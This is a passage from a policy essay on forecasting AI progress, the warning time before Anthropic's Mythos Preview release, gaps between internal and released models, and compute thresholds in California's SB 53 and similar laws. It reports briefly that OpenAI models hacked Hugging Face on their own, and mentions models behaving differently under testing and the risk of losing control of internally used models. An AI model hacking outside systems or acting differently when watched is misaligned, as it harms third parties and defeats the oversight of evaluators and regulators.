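*r* = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If *r* is above 1, efficiency grows faster than the effort put into improving it. AI researchers would then find improvements that let them do more research on the same chips, and progress would keep accelerating. If *r* is below 1, each improvement is harder to find than the last and progress slows.

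Davidson compares two ways to calculate the ratio's numerator. Suppose a company trains its best 2025 model with 10^25 FLOP and its best 2026 model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

- The company asks how much compute its 2025 methods would have needed to match the 2026 model. If the answer is 10^26 FLOP, methods improved by a factor of 3.3.
- The company runs its 2026 methods with only 10^25 FLOP, and asks how much compute the 2025 methods would have needed to match that smaller model. If the answer is 2.5 × 10^25, methods improved by a factor of 2.5.

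The smaller figure is the right one if research speeds up but the supply of chips hardly grows. With these numbers, an *r* of 1.2 under the first calculation becomes about 0.9 under the second, which changes the forecast from runaway to slowing progress.

Davidson thinks the real difference is small, because companies probably measure their methods every few months and compute doesn't grow much in that time. But this is a guess about unpublished practice, so Davidson asks companies to publish the data behind such comparisons. Outsiders can't produce the data, because they would have to train models with both the company's old methods and its new ones. From the published data, rivals would learn how much the company's methods had improved, which might encourage them, but not what the improvements were.

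### Are capability tests enough?

Anyone can test a released model, so it is reasonable to ask why the public also needs its training figures. People care about what AI can do, and tests measure that more directly than compute or loss. Tests also showed the large improvement from GPT-4o to o3, when OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI reports that groundbreaking results in mathematics began at a loss of about 0.76, but a forecaster could not have predicted this from the whole loss curve up to that point.

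Tests are much less helpful for explaining a change in the speed of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability. Three showed a clear acceleration, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as earlier ones. But several curves fitted about equally well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. The three measures also concentrate on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train models to get them right, so progress elsewhere may have been slower.

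Quite different causes can also explain the same scores. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and attributed most of the speed-up to help from AI. The pseudonymous nostalgebraist noted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's scores had also begun rising about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. AI agents were too weak at the time to explain that change. Anthropic's scores sped up in late 2025, so nostalgebraist asked whether Anthropic had reached the same stage later, by using much more reinforcement learning.

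If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic has moved to a faster but fairly steady rate, while if METR is right, the rate could keep rising as the AI researchers improve. Anthropic could help outsiders decide which is right by publishing how much compute it spent on reinforcement learning for each model. A sharp increase in late 2025 would favour nostalgebraist's explanation.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. When every leading model scores nearly full marks on a test, the scores can't show which is better, but loss still differs between models.

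Outside forecasters need both training loss and test scores to see when the two disagree. In 2026, OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its trend while general indexes of ability did not, a discrepancy nobody outside the company would have known about without the loss figures. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative hypothesis that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as a longer chain of reasoning. A model with much better pretraining might then gain less than expected on tests that reward long reasoning. METR proposed this in a note that had received less review than its usual reports.

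### Do the companies know any better?

Companies with all these figures may still forecast badly. METR saw confidential evidence in its assessment of Anthropic, and said that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to interpret it. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss accurately before training finished, but Pachocki doesn't know what abilities the next fall in loss will bring. Publishing everything would not let outsiders make reliable forecasts that insiders can't.

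Disclosure would still correct outside forecasters' mistakes about what has already happened. Anthropic's remark about 10^26 FLOP was not a forecast, and it led Nesov to cut one estimate to a quarter. Before the disclosures, outsiders had to rely on much weaker evidence. Earlier in 2026, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd looked at test scores, company revenue and chip rental prices, reasoning that rapidly improving algorithms would make chips more valuable and push prices up. Todd concluded that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress a lot. METR's later finding for Anthropic was less reassuring. Progress may have sped up in between, but METR could also use internal evidence that Todd did not have.

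Outsiders may also interpret the figures in ways that a company's own staff have not considered or have less reason to publicise. Within about a week of OpenAI's post, outsiders had calculated the size of the acceleration, proposed a competing explanation for it and raised the possible problem with the tokeniser. OpenAI forecasts that an avalanche of pretraining advances could conceivably come as soon as 2027. Outsiders can check that forecast only if OpenAI keeps publishing its losses.

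## Surprise releases and the loss of time to prepare

Forecasts of AI progress are useful partly because they give people time to prepare. This warning time starts when outsiders learn that a capability is coming and ends when it is in use. If a new model will be good at breaking into computers, software companies can use that time to fix security flaws in their products, and governments can check the computer systems of hospitals and power stations.

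The length of the warning period depends on which group's first use marks its end. A company's own staff use a new model first, then selected partners, then the general public. Criminals may have to wait until a rival releases a model with weaker safeguards.

### From the start of training to the announcement

The table divides the path to public knowledge into five stages and lists the disclosure that would help most at each. The dates are for Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability led Anthropic to restrict its release in April 2026.

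| Stage | Date for Mythos Preview | Disclosure that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Training begins | Unpublished | The date and planned compute, so that governments and outside testers can reserve staff |
| The developer sees the capability | During training, date unpublished | Pretraining loss and early test results, at least to a government institute |
| The company uses the model internally | 24 February 2026 | The date, with an assessment of the risks of internal use |
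| Selected outsiders learn | By 26 March | Detailed test results, and access for people who defend software |
| The public learns | 26 March through a leak, 7 April officially | Test results and a safety report |

The earliest disclosures are the least specific. A company knows how much compute it plans to use well before it can test the finished model, but only tests can show whether the model is good at hacking, and by then some of the time to prepare has passed.

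### What people knew before April

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, early signs during training suggested very strong general abilities. For the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely, in case the model damaged the company's own systems. Staff got access on 24 February. Anthropic also published a risk report that month, but the most capable model discussed in the report was the older Claude Opus 4.6.

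The public learned of a new Anthropic model by accident, because the company had left close to 3,000 unpublished files, including a draft announcement, where anyone could search them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported on 26 March that the draft described a model larger than Anthropic's Opus series and "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Anthropic expected a wave of such models to exploit software flaws faster than defenders could respond. It confirmed to Nolan that early customers were testing the model, and officially announced it 12 days later.

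Specialists had seen earlier signs. In *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, the think tank IAPS points to sophisticated hacking by models throughout 2025 and a notable jump with Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Nolan adds that in the same month GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI rated "high capability" for cybersecurity. Anthropic had also caught a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to attack roughly 30 organisations. Anyone following these developments knew that models were getting better at hacking, but not that such a large improvement was weeks away.

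### Seven months ahead of trend

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the straight-line trend since early 2025. The model was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Someone extending the trend would have expected this level of ability around November, but it arrived in April. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead.

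Most of those tests measure how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations exceeded their 2025 level by 142% in April and 262% in May, but Anthropic had also promised up to $100 million in credits for the search. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily checked piece of free software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

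The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model separately and reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that it was a step up over earlier models in a field that was already improving fast. Epoch AI notes that Mythos Preview completed one of the institute's simulated attacks in 3 of 10 attempts, and that no other model had completed it.

An early checkpoint, a version saved during training, was only about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5. If Anthropic had warned outsiders based on that version alone, the warning would have understated how well later versions could hack. A company that gives early notice therefore needs to update it as training continues.

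### What the restricted release achieved

On 7 April Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that about 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by early June. On 9 June Anthropic released a more capable model in two forms: Fable 5, offered to everyone with safeguards that blocked hacking tasks, and Mythos 5, offered without those safeguards to a small number of trusted partners. Defenders therefore had 63 days before the public could use even a guarded model of this class.

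Anthropic's public record of flaws found in open-source software lists far more findings than fixes. Anyone can read the code of such software, and volunteers often maintain it. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reported that Anthropic had marked 217 of the 37,966 findings as fixed, 419 as withdrawn and 1,654 as duplicates. Since September, the record had gained nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes.

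Comparing 217 with 37,966 exaggerates the failure, because maintainers can't fix a flaw before they hear of it. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, puts the number of flaws reported to maintainers but not yet fixed at 4,866. Counting only those and the 217 fixed flaws, about 4% have been fixed, which is still low. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, also points out that only the open-source work is visible from outside. If Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own software and quietly repairs it, the repair doesn't appear in the record.

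The partners' accounts are more favourable. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said it completed a year's worth of penetration testing (trial attacks on its own systems) in under three weeks, though it credited frontier models in general, not just Mythos Preview. Large companies with security teams probably benefited a good deal from the restricted period, while volunteer maintainers mostly ended up with more flaws to fix. In October Anthropic reorganised defenders' access into three tiers. Drew Todd reported in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI* that experts still saw fixing flaws as the bottleneck.

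### A forecast that missed

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants in a forecasting tournament whether an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. On average, superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave it a 2.3% chance, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a model that had scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold.

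Secrecy doesn't explain most of that miss. The forecasters were looking three years ahead, and nobody at the companies knew in 2022 what their models would do in 2025. The public also had a clear warning in July 2024, when Google DeepMind announced a score of 28, one point short of gold.

But secrecy did hide the most recent progress. The evaluation project MathArena gave the 2025 problems to the best publicly available models, and the highest score was 13 points, below the 19 needed for bronze. Anyone who judged the state of AI from released models that week would have underestimated the top AI score by 22 points. Delaney and Acharya noted that OpenAI did not plan to release its model for months.

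### The gap between internal and released models

Delaney and Acharya wrote in August 2025 that leading models spend months inside companies before release. They approved of the time spent on safety testing, but expected the delay to grow, because a company whose model speeds up AI research has good reason to keep it from competitors. Some models may never be released. They proposed using the delay as an "adaptation buffer", in which security firms would use the new model to look for flaws before attackers could get it. Anthropic did much the same in April 2026.

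Earlier in 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, had published *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a study by Charlotte Stix and colleagues of how AI companies use their own models internally. They worried that a company could automate AI research with its models under little outside oversight. Its staff might lose control of the models, or a small group might gain enormous power before anyone else noticed. They wanted companies to cover internal use in their safety policies and to share information about it with selected outsiders, including governments. Their concerns overlap with Kokotajlo's argument against secret training. Outsiders would need the information before release, since a safety report published at release comes too late for these dangers.

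Anthropic's December 2026 chart gives unusually exact figures for the gap. 机器之心 lists the scores on the company's own index, which combines many tests of ability:

| Model | Date in 2026 | Status | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June | Released | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August | Released | 174.6 |
| Internal model | August | Unreleased | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | September | Released | 177.4 |
| Internal model | September | Unreleased | 181.8 |
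| Fable 5.2 | Autumn | Released | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November | Unreleased | 186.3 |

In early December, customers still could not use a Claude model as capable as the one Anthropic had in September. Kaplan confirmed that the November model was the strongest in use inside the company. It scored 6.9 points higher than Fable 5.2. Released models had gained 7.5 points between June and September, so at that rate the lead equaled a little under three months of progress.

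A similar calculation for OpenAI gives a slightly smaller gap. Its unreleased November model had a pretraining loss 0.029 lower than GPT-6.2 Astra's. At the rate Cotra, Denain and Cunningham measured for 2026, a fall of that size takes about ten weeks. Neither figure is a forecast of how long the public will wait, since either company could release its model next week or keep it for a year.

As progress speeds up, a ten-week lead gives outsiders less time to prepare for each new level of ability. What staff do with the model before release also matters. Amodei has said that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Evaluators inside the company could test the model during those two weeks, but the public would gain warning time only if the evaluators could publish their findings.

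### Would the size of the training run have been enough?

Some evidence suggests that knowing the size of the training run would have helped. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz argues that Mythos Preview was roughly what one should have expected from a larger model at that date, and that the real change was the renewed ability to make models larger. If so, an outsider who learned the run's size early in training could have predicted an unusually capable model at least six weeks before the official announcement.

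Anthropic's own explanation is different. It found that its models' scores had been rising between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it placed the change in trend. It attributed the gains it could identify to advances by human researchers, but withheld the details from the public as "research-sensitive", though outside reviewers learned more. If those advances caused most of the gains, an observer who looked only at compute would have expected a weaker model than the one Anthropic produced. Both explanations could be right, since a research advance might have made a larger model worth training, but Anthropic has not published enough for outsiders to tell how much each contributed.

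Pretraining loss would probably have been a better signal than compute because it also reflects better methods. Mythos Preview had a loss of 0.250, compared with 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a year earlier. Anthropic could measure this before later training began. The figure would have indicated that a much stronger model was coming, but not how good it would be at hacking.

That omission is serious for a software company. It can't repair its products just by knowing that a competitor of OpenAI has done a large training run, and if it tightened security after every such run, it would soon stop bothering. It could act on Anthropic's leaked draft because staff had tested the model and found out what it could do. Similarly, in the olympiad case, forecasters would have learned far more from a practice score by OpenAI's unreleased model than from its compute.

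Test results were therefore a more useful warning than training figures in both cases. The figures would have helped mainly the people who decide when to test, such as a government institute preparing to examine the first usable version.

### Telling defenders without telling attackers

Early notice can also do harm. Criminals who hear that defenders will soon get a powerful tool for finding flaws may hurry to exploit the ones they already know. Spies learn which model is worth stealing, and competitors learn that a new level of ability is within reach. Z.ai caught up with Mythos at hacking within about six months, although nobody has shown that the April announcement sped up its work.

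Supporters of early notice reply that a company can tell defenders first, and they cite Glasswing. The example only partly supports them, because Glasswing restricted access to Mythos Preview but not news of it. Anthropic publicly described the model's abilities on the day the programme began, and the leak had already revealed much of this to attackers. Glasswing is better evidence that a company can publicly announce a dangerous ability while keeping the tool from most people. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 officially catalogued flaws it could trace to Anthropic. That is mildly reassuring, though victims don't detect every attack.

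The US government has tried something closer to private notice. Semafor reports that officials asked leading companies to submit their most powerful models for a cybersecurity assessment 30 days before release, under a framework that the White House doesn't plan to publish. Semafor's columnist acknowledged that secrecy does little to build confidence in the assessments, but thought the head start could be valuable for both attack and defence. People who run foreign hospitals or free software projects would presumably not get that head start.

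Notice given thirty days before release can also come quite late. Under that schedule, Anthropic would have submitted Mythos Preview on 8 March, 12 days after its staff began using it widely. If the danger comes from internal use, the notice period has to start earlier.

### How to measure warning time

The simplest method is to record dates. A chart in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* already marks internal access to Mythos Preview separately from its release. If every developer published the date of each stage, researchers could compare companies and see whether the intervals were shrinking. For Mythos Preview, the figures depend on where one starts counting and whose use one counts:

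- Outsiders learned of the model 30 days after Anthropic's staff started using it widely, so they had no warning at all of internal use.
- The public had 75 days between the leak and the release of Fable 5, or 63 days from the official announcement.
- The public would have had 105 days if Anthropic had announced the model when internal use began.

Release dates alone don't show how surprising a model was. Epoch AI's "seven months ahead of trend" is one measure of surprise, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes the same jump in similar terms. Forecasters should fix their trend lines before a release. Several curves usually fit the earlier data, so forecasters who choose afterward could pick the one that makes the model look most or least surprising. They could also publish probabilities in advance, as the olympiad forecasters did.

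By early November, maintainers had fixed 217 of the reported open-source flaws in about seven months, or roughly one a day. At that rate, fixing the remaining 4,866 would take about 13 years. The true figure is probably lower, because some fixes may not have been recorded yet and maintainers will deal with the worst flaws first. But no plausible disclosure rule would have given maintainers years to prepare, so they need more people and better repair tools as well as an earlier warning.

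## Whether laws based on training compute work when the figures are secret

Several governments now require AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, which could give outsiders some of the warning they lacked before Mythos Preview. Most of these duties apply only when training a model took more than a set number of operations (FLOP), called a compute threshold. The laws therefore rely on a model's training compute, which its developer knows but outsiders usually have to guess.

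### What a compute threshold needs

Lawmakers like compute thresholds because a company plans how much compute it will use, so it can tell before training starts whether the law will apply. It couldn't tell this from test results, because the model doesn't exist yet. Large training runs are also expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies.

The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, which required companies to report training runs above that size to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Later that year, California used the same number in SB 53, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

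A law based on training compute works only if lawmakers set the threshold at the right level and developers count their compute honestly. Someone outside the company also has to notice when a required report is missing, and lawmakers have to lower the threshold as better methods reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model.

Even an honest compute total depends on which training the law counts. The legal text on the California Department of Technology's *transparency in frontier ai act* page includes the original training run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. If pretraining took 7 × 10^25 FLOP and later training took 4 × 10^25, pretraining alone would fall below California's threshold, but the total of 1.1 × 10^26 would exceed it. The text doesn't specify whether a smaller model's total includes the compute used for a larger model that taught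 it. Casper and colleagues criticised this kind of omission in cost figures.

### Four laws and who sees the figures

| Law | Line | Main duties | Who learns the compute figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | The European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP, with heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a report with each new frontier model and report critical incidents; large developers also publish a safety framework | Nobody, unless the developer volunteers it |
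| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10^26 FLOP, with the main duties above $500 million | Register with the state, publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Not the public |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Follows California's approach | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers from 2028 | Presumably the auditors |

The EU law goes furthest in getting the figure to a regulator. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The developer must also record the model's compute and training time in technical documents that the Commission's AI Office can request. The Commission must publish a list of these models, but it does not have to publish their compute.

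Under California's SB 53, developers decide for themselves whether they have crossed the training compute threshold. All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, as the National Law Review explains, but the report doesn't have to include training compute. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a guide to carrying out the law, describes its approach as letting companies manage risks and disclose their evidence while government bodies check their claims, but companies disclose no evidence about compute that the government could check.

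SB 53 inspired the laws in New York and Illinois, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* describes all three as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. They differ in their reporting deadlines and in how closely they scrutinise developers. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, while California's deadline depends on the incident's severity. The Illinois audits may matter most for checking compute, since an auditor could hardly confirm that a developer had reported on every covered model without knowing how much compute each one took.

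### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced a security breach. Within days OpenAI said its models were responsible and had acted on their own (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI admits its models hacked Hugging Face on their own*). The next month OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

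SB 53 did not cover the break-in. In *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake. Wiener also wrote SB 1047, the broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed.

According to IT之家, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish later said the incident fell outside the rules because they relied on a threshold of 10^26 FLOP alone. That may be true, but SB 53 also defines reportable incidents narrowly. Most of its categories require death, physical injury or harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 serious casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its own developer in a way that materially increases such a risk. A break-in at another company might meet none of these conditions, however much compute went into training the model.

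Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because OpenAI has not published how much compute it used to train the models involved. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that analysts already estimated some recent OpenAI models to be above 10^26 FLOP. If the models that broke into Hugging Face also exceeded that threshold, lowering it would have made no difference, and California would need a broader definition of an incident.

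### What Anthropic disclosed

On 4 December 2026, the day Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve, McCandlish disclosed that most of that year's Claude models, including some that had advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, and some with much less.

McCandlish concluded that compute is a poorer guide to the pace of progress than people had expected, because many recent gains came from better algorithms. He also concluded that progress could speed up without larger training runs, since AI systems are doing more of the work of improving those algorithms. He wanted regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of individual runs.

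Anthropic limited how much the disclosure could help competitors by publishing very little. It didn't give compute totals for individual models or name the models below the threshold. It also didn't publish a counting method, though it did clarify that later training is included.

Vladimir Nesov, whose estimates Anthropic's remark had contradicted, tried to work out which of its models had exceeded 10^26 FLOP. He thought the Mythos and Fable models could still have done so, and probably Opus 5.5 as well, while several earlier Opus models fell below that threshold. If he is right, SB 53 covers Anthropic as a company but not most of its models. The law counts a company as a frontier developer once it has trained, or begun to train, one model above the threshold. But the duty to publish a report applies to each frontier model separately, so Anthropic could release an Opus model below the threshold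 without one. Anthropic publishes long safety reports on such models anyway, but that part of SB 53 would not prevent it from stopping.

Anthropic had given a smaller hint before California passed the law. Around the beginning of March 2025, it told a writer quoted in Willison (2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that future models would be much bigger. A legislator who read this could reasonably have expected the next generation of Claude models to exceed the law's compute threshold, but most of those released in 2026 didn't.

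### Who would notice a missing report?

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its Astra models without the risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one on loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported the group's view that the releases might have broken SB 53. The group could make the accusation because OpenAI's commitment was public and anyone could see that the documents were missing.

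A watchdog would find it much harder to check a developer that published nothing and said its model was below the threshold. If Epoch AI gave the model a "speculative" estimate of 10^26 FLOP, the true figure could be anywhere from about 3 × 10^24, below even the European threshold, to 3 × 10^27, far above the Californian one. Nesov first put the Opus 4 models at three times California's threshold, then revised his estimate to about a quarter below it. Before the revision, someone relying on his figures might have accused Anthropic of failing to report on models that the law didn't cover.

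Companies that rent out chips know how many each customer used and for how long, so regulators could ask them. SB 1047 would have placed duties on such companies, as CSIS notes, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to developers. Rental records would not always be enough, because some developers own their chips and a bill for chip time doesn't show how much of that time went to one model.

A lower compute threshold also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a developer has crossed it. At the chip speed assumed earlier, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take 50,000 H100 chips about two months. A company with 100,000 of them could finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in three days, which would be hard to distinguish from its ordinary work. A law with a lower threshold therefore has to rely more on the developer's own count.

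### The proposal to lower the line

When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called the bill's threshold of 10^26 FLOP a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 FLOP for models from large developers. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because if Anthropic does train more efficiently, more of its capable models fall between the two thresholds. He thought that was reasonable.

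When a company asks for a rule that will affect it more than its competitors, that is some evidence of good faith. But Anthropic would sacrifice fairly little, because it already does much of what such a law would require. A newer company would have to hire people to do that work.

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected in October to a federal bill that he said Anthropic had written. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked, "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" He thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but he warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and harm startups.

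Sacks has a point about laws that rely on a compute threshold alone. At the chip price assumed earlier, 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, which a well-funded startup can afford, and the price will probably fall. But his objection is much weaker if the law applies only to large developers, as Anthropic's proposal would, according to McCandlish. Under California's law, a startup could train a model with that much compute and avoid the heaviest duties until its revenue passed $500 million.

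California's wording also protects startups that adapt someone else's model. It counts the compute "the person has used", so a company that downloads a huge model and fine-tunes it with a little compute doesn't become a frontier developer. A federal law that counted the original developer's compute toward the total of everyone who modified the model would cover far more companies. Whether Sacks is right therefore depends as much on clauses like this as on the compute threshold.

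### Should the line rise or fall?

People who study SB 53 have worried that its threshold of 10^26 FLOP could cover too many companies or miss risky models. The law firm Orrick, in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), pointed out that more companies will cross a fixed threshold as they buy more computing power. The Carnegie Endowment was concerned about risky models like DeepSeek's latest, which fell below the threshold even though US government tests had found them far easier to hijack or "jailbreak" (trick into ignoring their safety rules) than comparable American models.

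Both can happen at once, and which error is worse depends on the law's purpose. A law meant to cover only the leading companies should raise its compute threshold as their training runs grow, while one meant to cover every model above some level of danger should lower it as methods improve. Sacks assumes the first purpose in asking about the frontier, and McCandlish assumes the second in complaining that capable models escape the law. A safety law has more reason to follow the second, because a dangerous model stays dangerous when a competitor builds a stronger one.

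Nobody outside the companies knows how fast a compute threshold should fall to keep up with algorithmic progress. Estimates of that progress range from about twofold to sixfold a year. If a legislature set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and lowered it each year to match, after three years it would be 1.25 × 10^25 at the slower rate and 4.6 × 10^23 at the faster one. The second figure is only about one and a half times the compute used to train GPT-3, and a run of that size now costs around $650,000.

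Lowering the threshold once, from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, would offset about two years of progress if training efficiency improves threefold a year, or 15 months if it improves sixfold. At the sixfold rate, a model as capable as one that needed 10^26 FLOP when California enacted SB 53 in September 2025 would need less than 10^25 from early 2027.

### Do only regulators need the numbers?

To enforce a training compute threshold, a government needs access to the developer's figure but doesn't need to publish it. Officials can check the figure against chip purchases and electricity bills without revealing it to competitors. Developers generally treat compute totals as commercially sensitive, so they would probably accept confidential reporting more readily than publication.

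This view is fairly persuasive in Europe, because the Commission both receives the figures and can propose changes to the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The officials who decide whether the threshold is still sensible will therefore have seen at least some of the evidence. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a serious risk if its capabilities or reach justify it.

In California, by contrast, only the Legislature can change SB 53's definition of a covered developer. An earlier version of the bill would have let the state's Attorney General adjust it. According to a California Assembly analysis, lawmakers removed this power and instead told the Department of Technology to advise them every year. SB 53 gives neither the Legislature nor the department the companies' compute figures.

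Anthropic began recommending a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in June but didn't reveal until December that most of its 2026 models fell below California's threshold, which was probably its best argument. Sacks attacked the lower threshold in October without that information. Governor Newsom published proposals for a stronger law on 18 November, 16 days before McCandlish's remarks. Anthropic may have told some officials privately, but the people arguing in public about where to set the threshold did not know how badly California's fitted one of the leading developers.

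Defenders of confidential reporting could reply that legislators set tax rates without reading anyone's tax return, using totals that the tax authority compiles from millions of returns. A regulator could similarly report how many models fell between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so readers could often work out which company a total described if it was detailed enough to be useful.

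Critics also need figures for individual models to test a proposed threshold. Anthropic's upper limit doesn't show how many Claude models a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover, because a model "under 10^26" might have taken 9 × 10^25 FLOP or 5 × 10^24. If each developer published one total per model, legislators could compare the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds by counting the models above each. Rivals would learn little about how to train a model from those totals, so the case for publishing them is stronger than the case for giving them only to regulators, at least where a legislature sets the threshold.

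### Lines based on revenue or capability

California's annual review must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These standards are useful for comparing compute with the main alternatives.

| Basis of the line | Known before training? | Simple to apply? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
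| Compute | Yes, approximately | Fairly, once the counting rules are clear | Not while developers keep it secret |
| Revenue | Yes | Yes | Often, from published or audited accounts |
| Capability | No | No | For released models, but not for internal ones |

Companies already report revenue to tax authorities and investors, so lying about it is risky. A revenue threshold also separates businesses that can afford lawyers and safety staff from those that can't. California's lawmakers raised the threshold in SB 53 from $100 million to $500 million before passing the bill. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* supports combining compute and revenue thresholds because this keeps the law's scope clear, but calls for a better definition of a frontier model.

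Revenue is a poor guide to danger, however. Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. A law based only on sales would miss a company like that, and would cover a supermarket chain that trained a small model to predict demand. A threshold based on yearly spending on AI research would fit better, though companies would argue about which spending counted. In California, the revenue threshold can't make up for a badly placed compute threshold either, because a company with billions in sales isn't a frontier developer unless it has trained, or is training, a model above 10^26 FLOP.

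A capability threshold would apply to any model that could do something dangerous, such as break into well-defended networks, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. It would therefore cover the efficient models that worry McCandlish. Regulators would also need less information about training, because they could test the model. But a developer can't tell whether a model crosses the threshold until training has begun, and an evaluator can miss an ability that a user later brings out with better tools. A model may also behave differently when it notices that it is being tested. A law that covers only released models also wouldn't address Kokotajlo's worry that companies will use their most powerful systems in secret.

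A law could still use training compute to determine which models need testing, and use the test results to determine what the developer must do next. A low compute threshold would then be less of a burden, because most models just above it would need little beyond testing. It would also reduce the harm from misjudging algorithmic progress. The developer would still have to report its compute honestly, since a model that nobody submitted for testing would escape both the tests and any requirements based on the results.

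Newsom's November proposals rely less on a compute threshold. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training and before release. It could order a company to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency, and could limit "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI system designs its own successor without human help. To enforce that limit, the state would need to know how much of a company's research is done by its AI systems, which is even harder to measure than compute and just as easy to keep secret.

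The Department of Technology's first recommendations on the definitions in SB 53 are due by 1 January 2027. It accepted public comments until 1 June 2026, six months before Anthropic's disclosure. The department can still consider McCandlish's remarks, because the law requires it to assess recent evidence. But the remarks give an upper limit for most of one company's models and nothing comparable for the others.

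## What the history of nuclear secrecy shows

Legislators who set compute thresholds without seeing the companies' figures are in a similar position to the American war planners of 1946. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes a plan from that January that called for 98 atomic bombs to attack 17 Soviet cities and another 98 in reserve. At the end of the year the United States had about seven. The military guarded that number so closely that the officers writing the plans did not know it.

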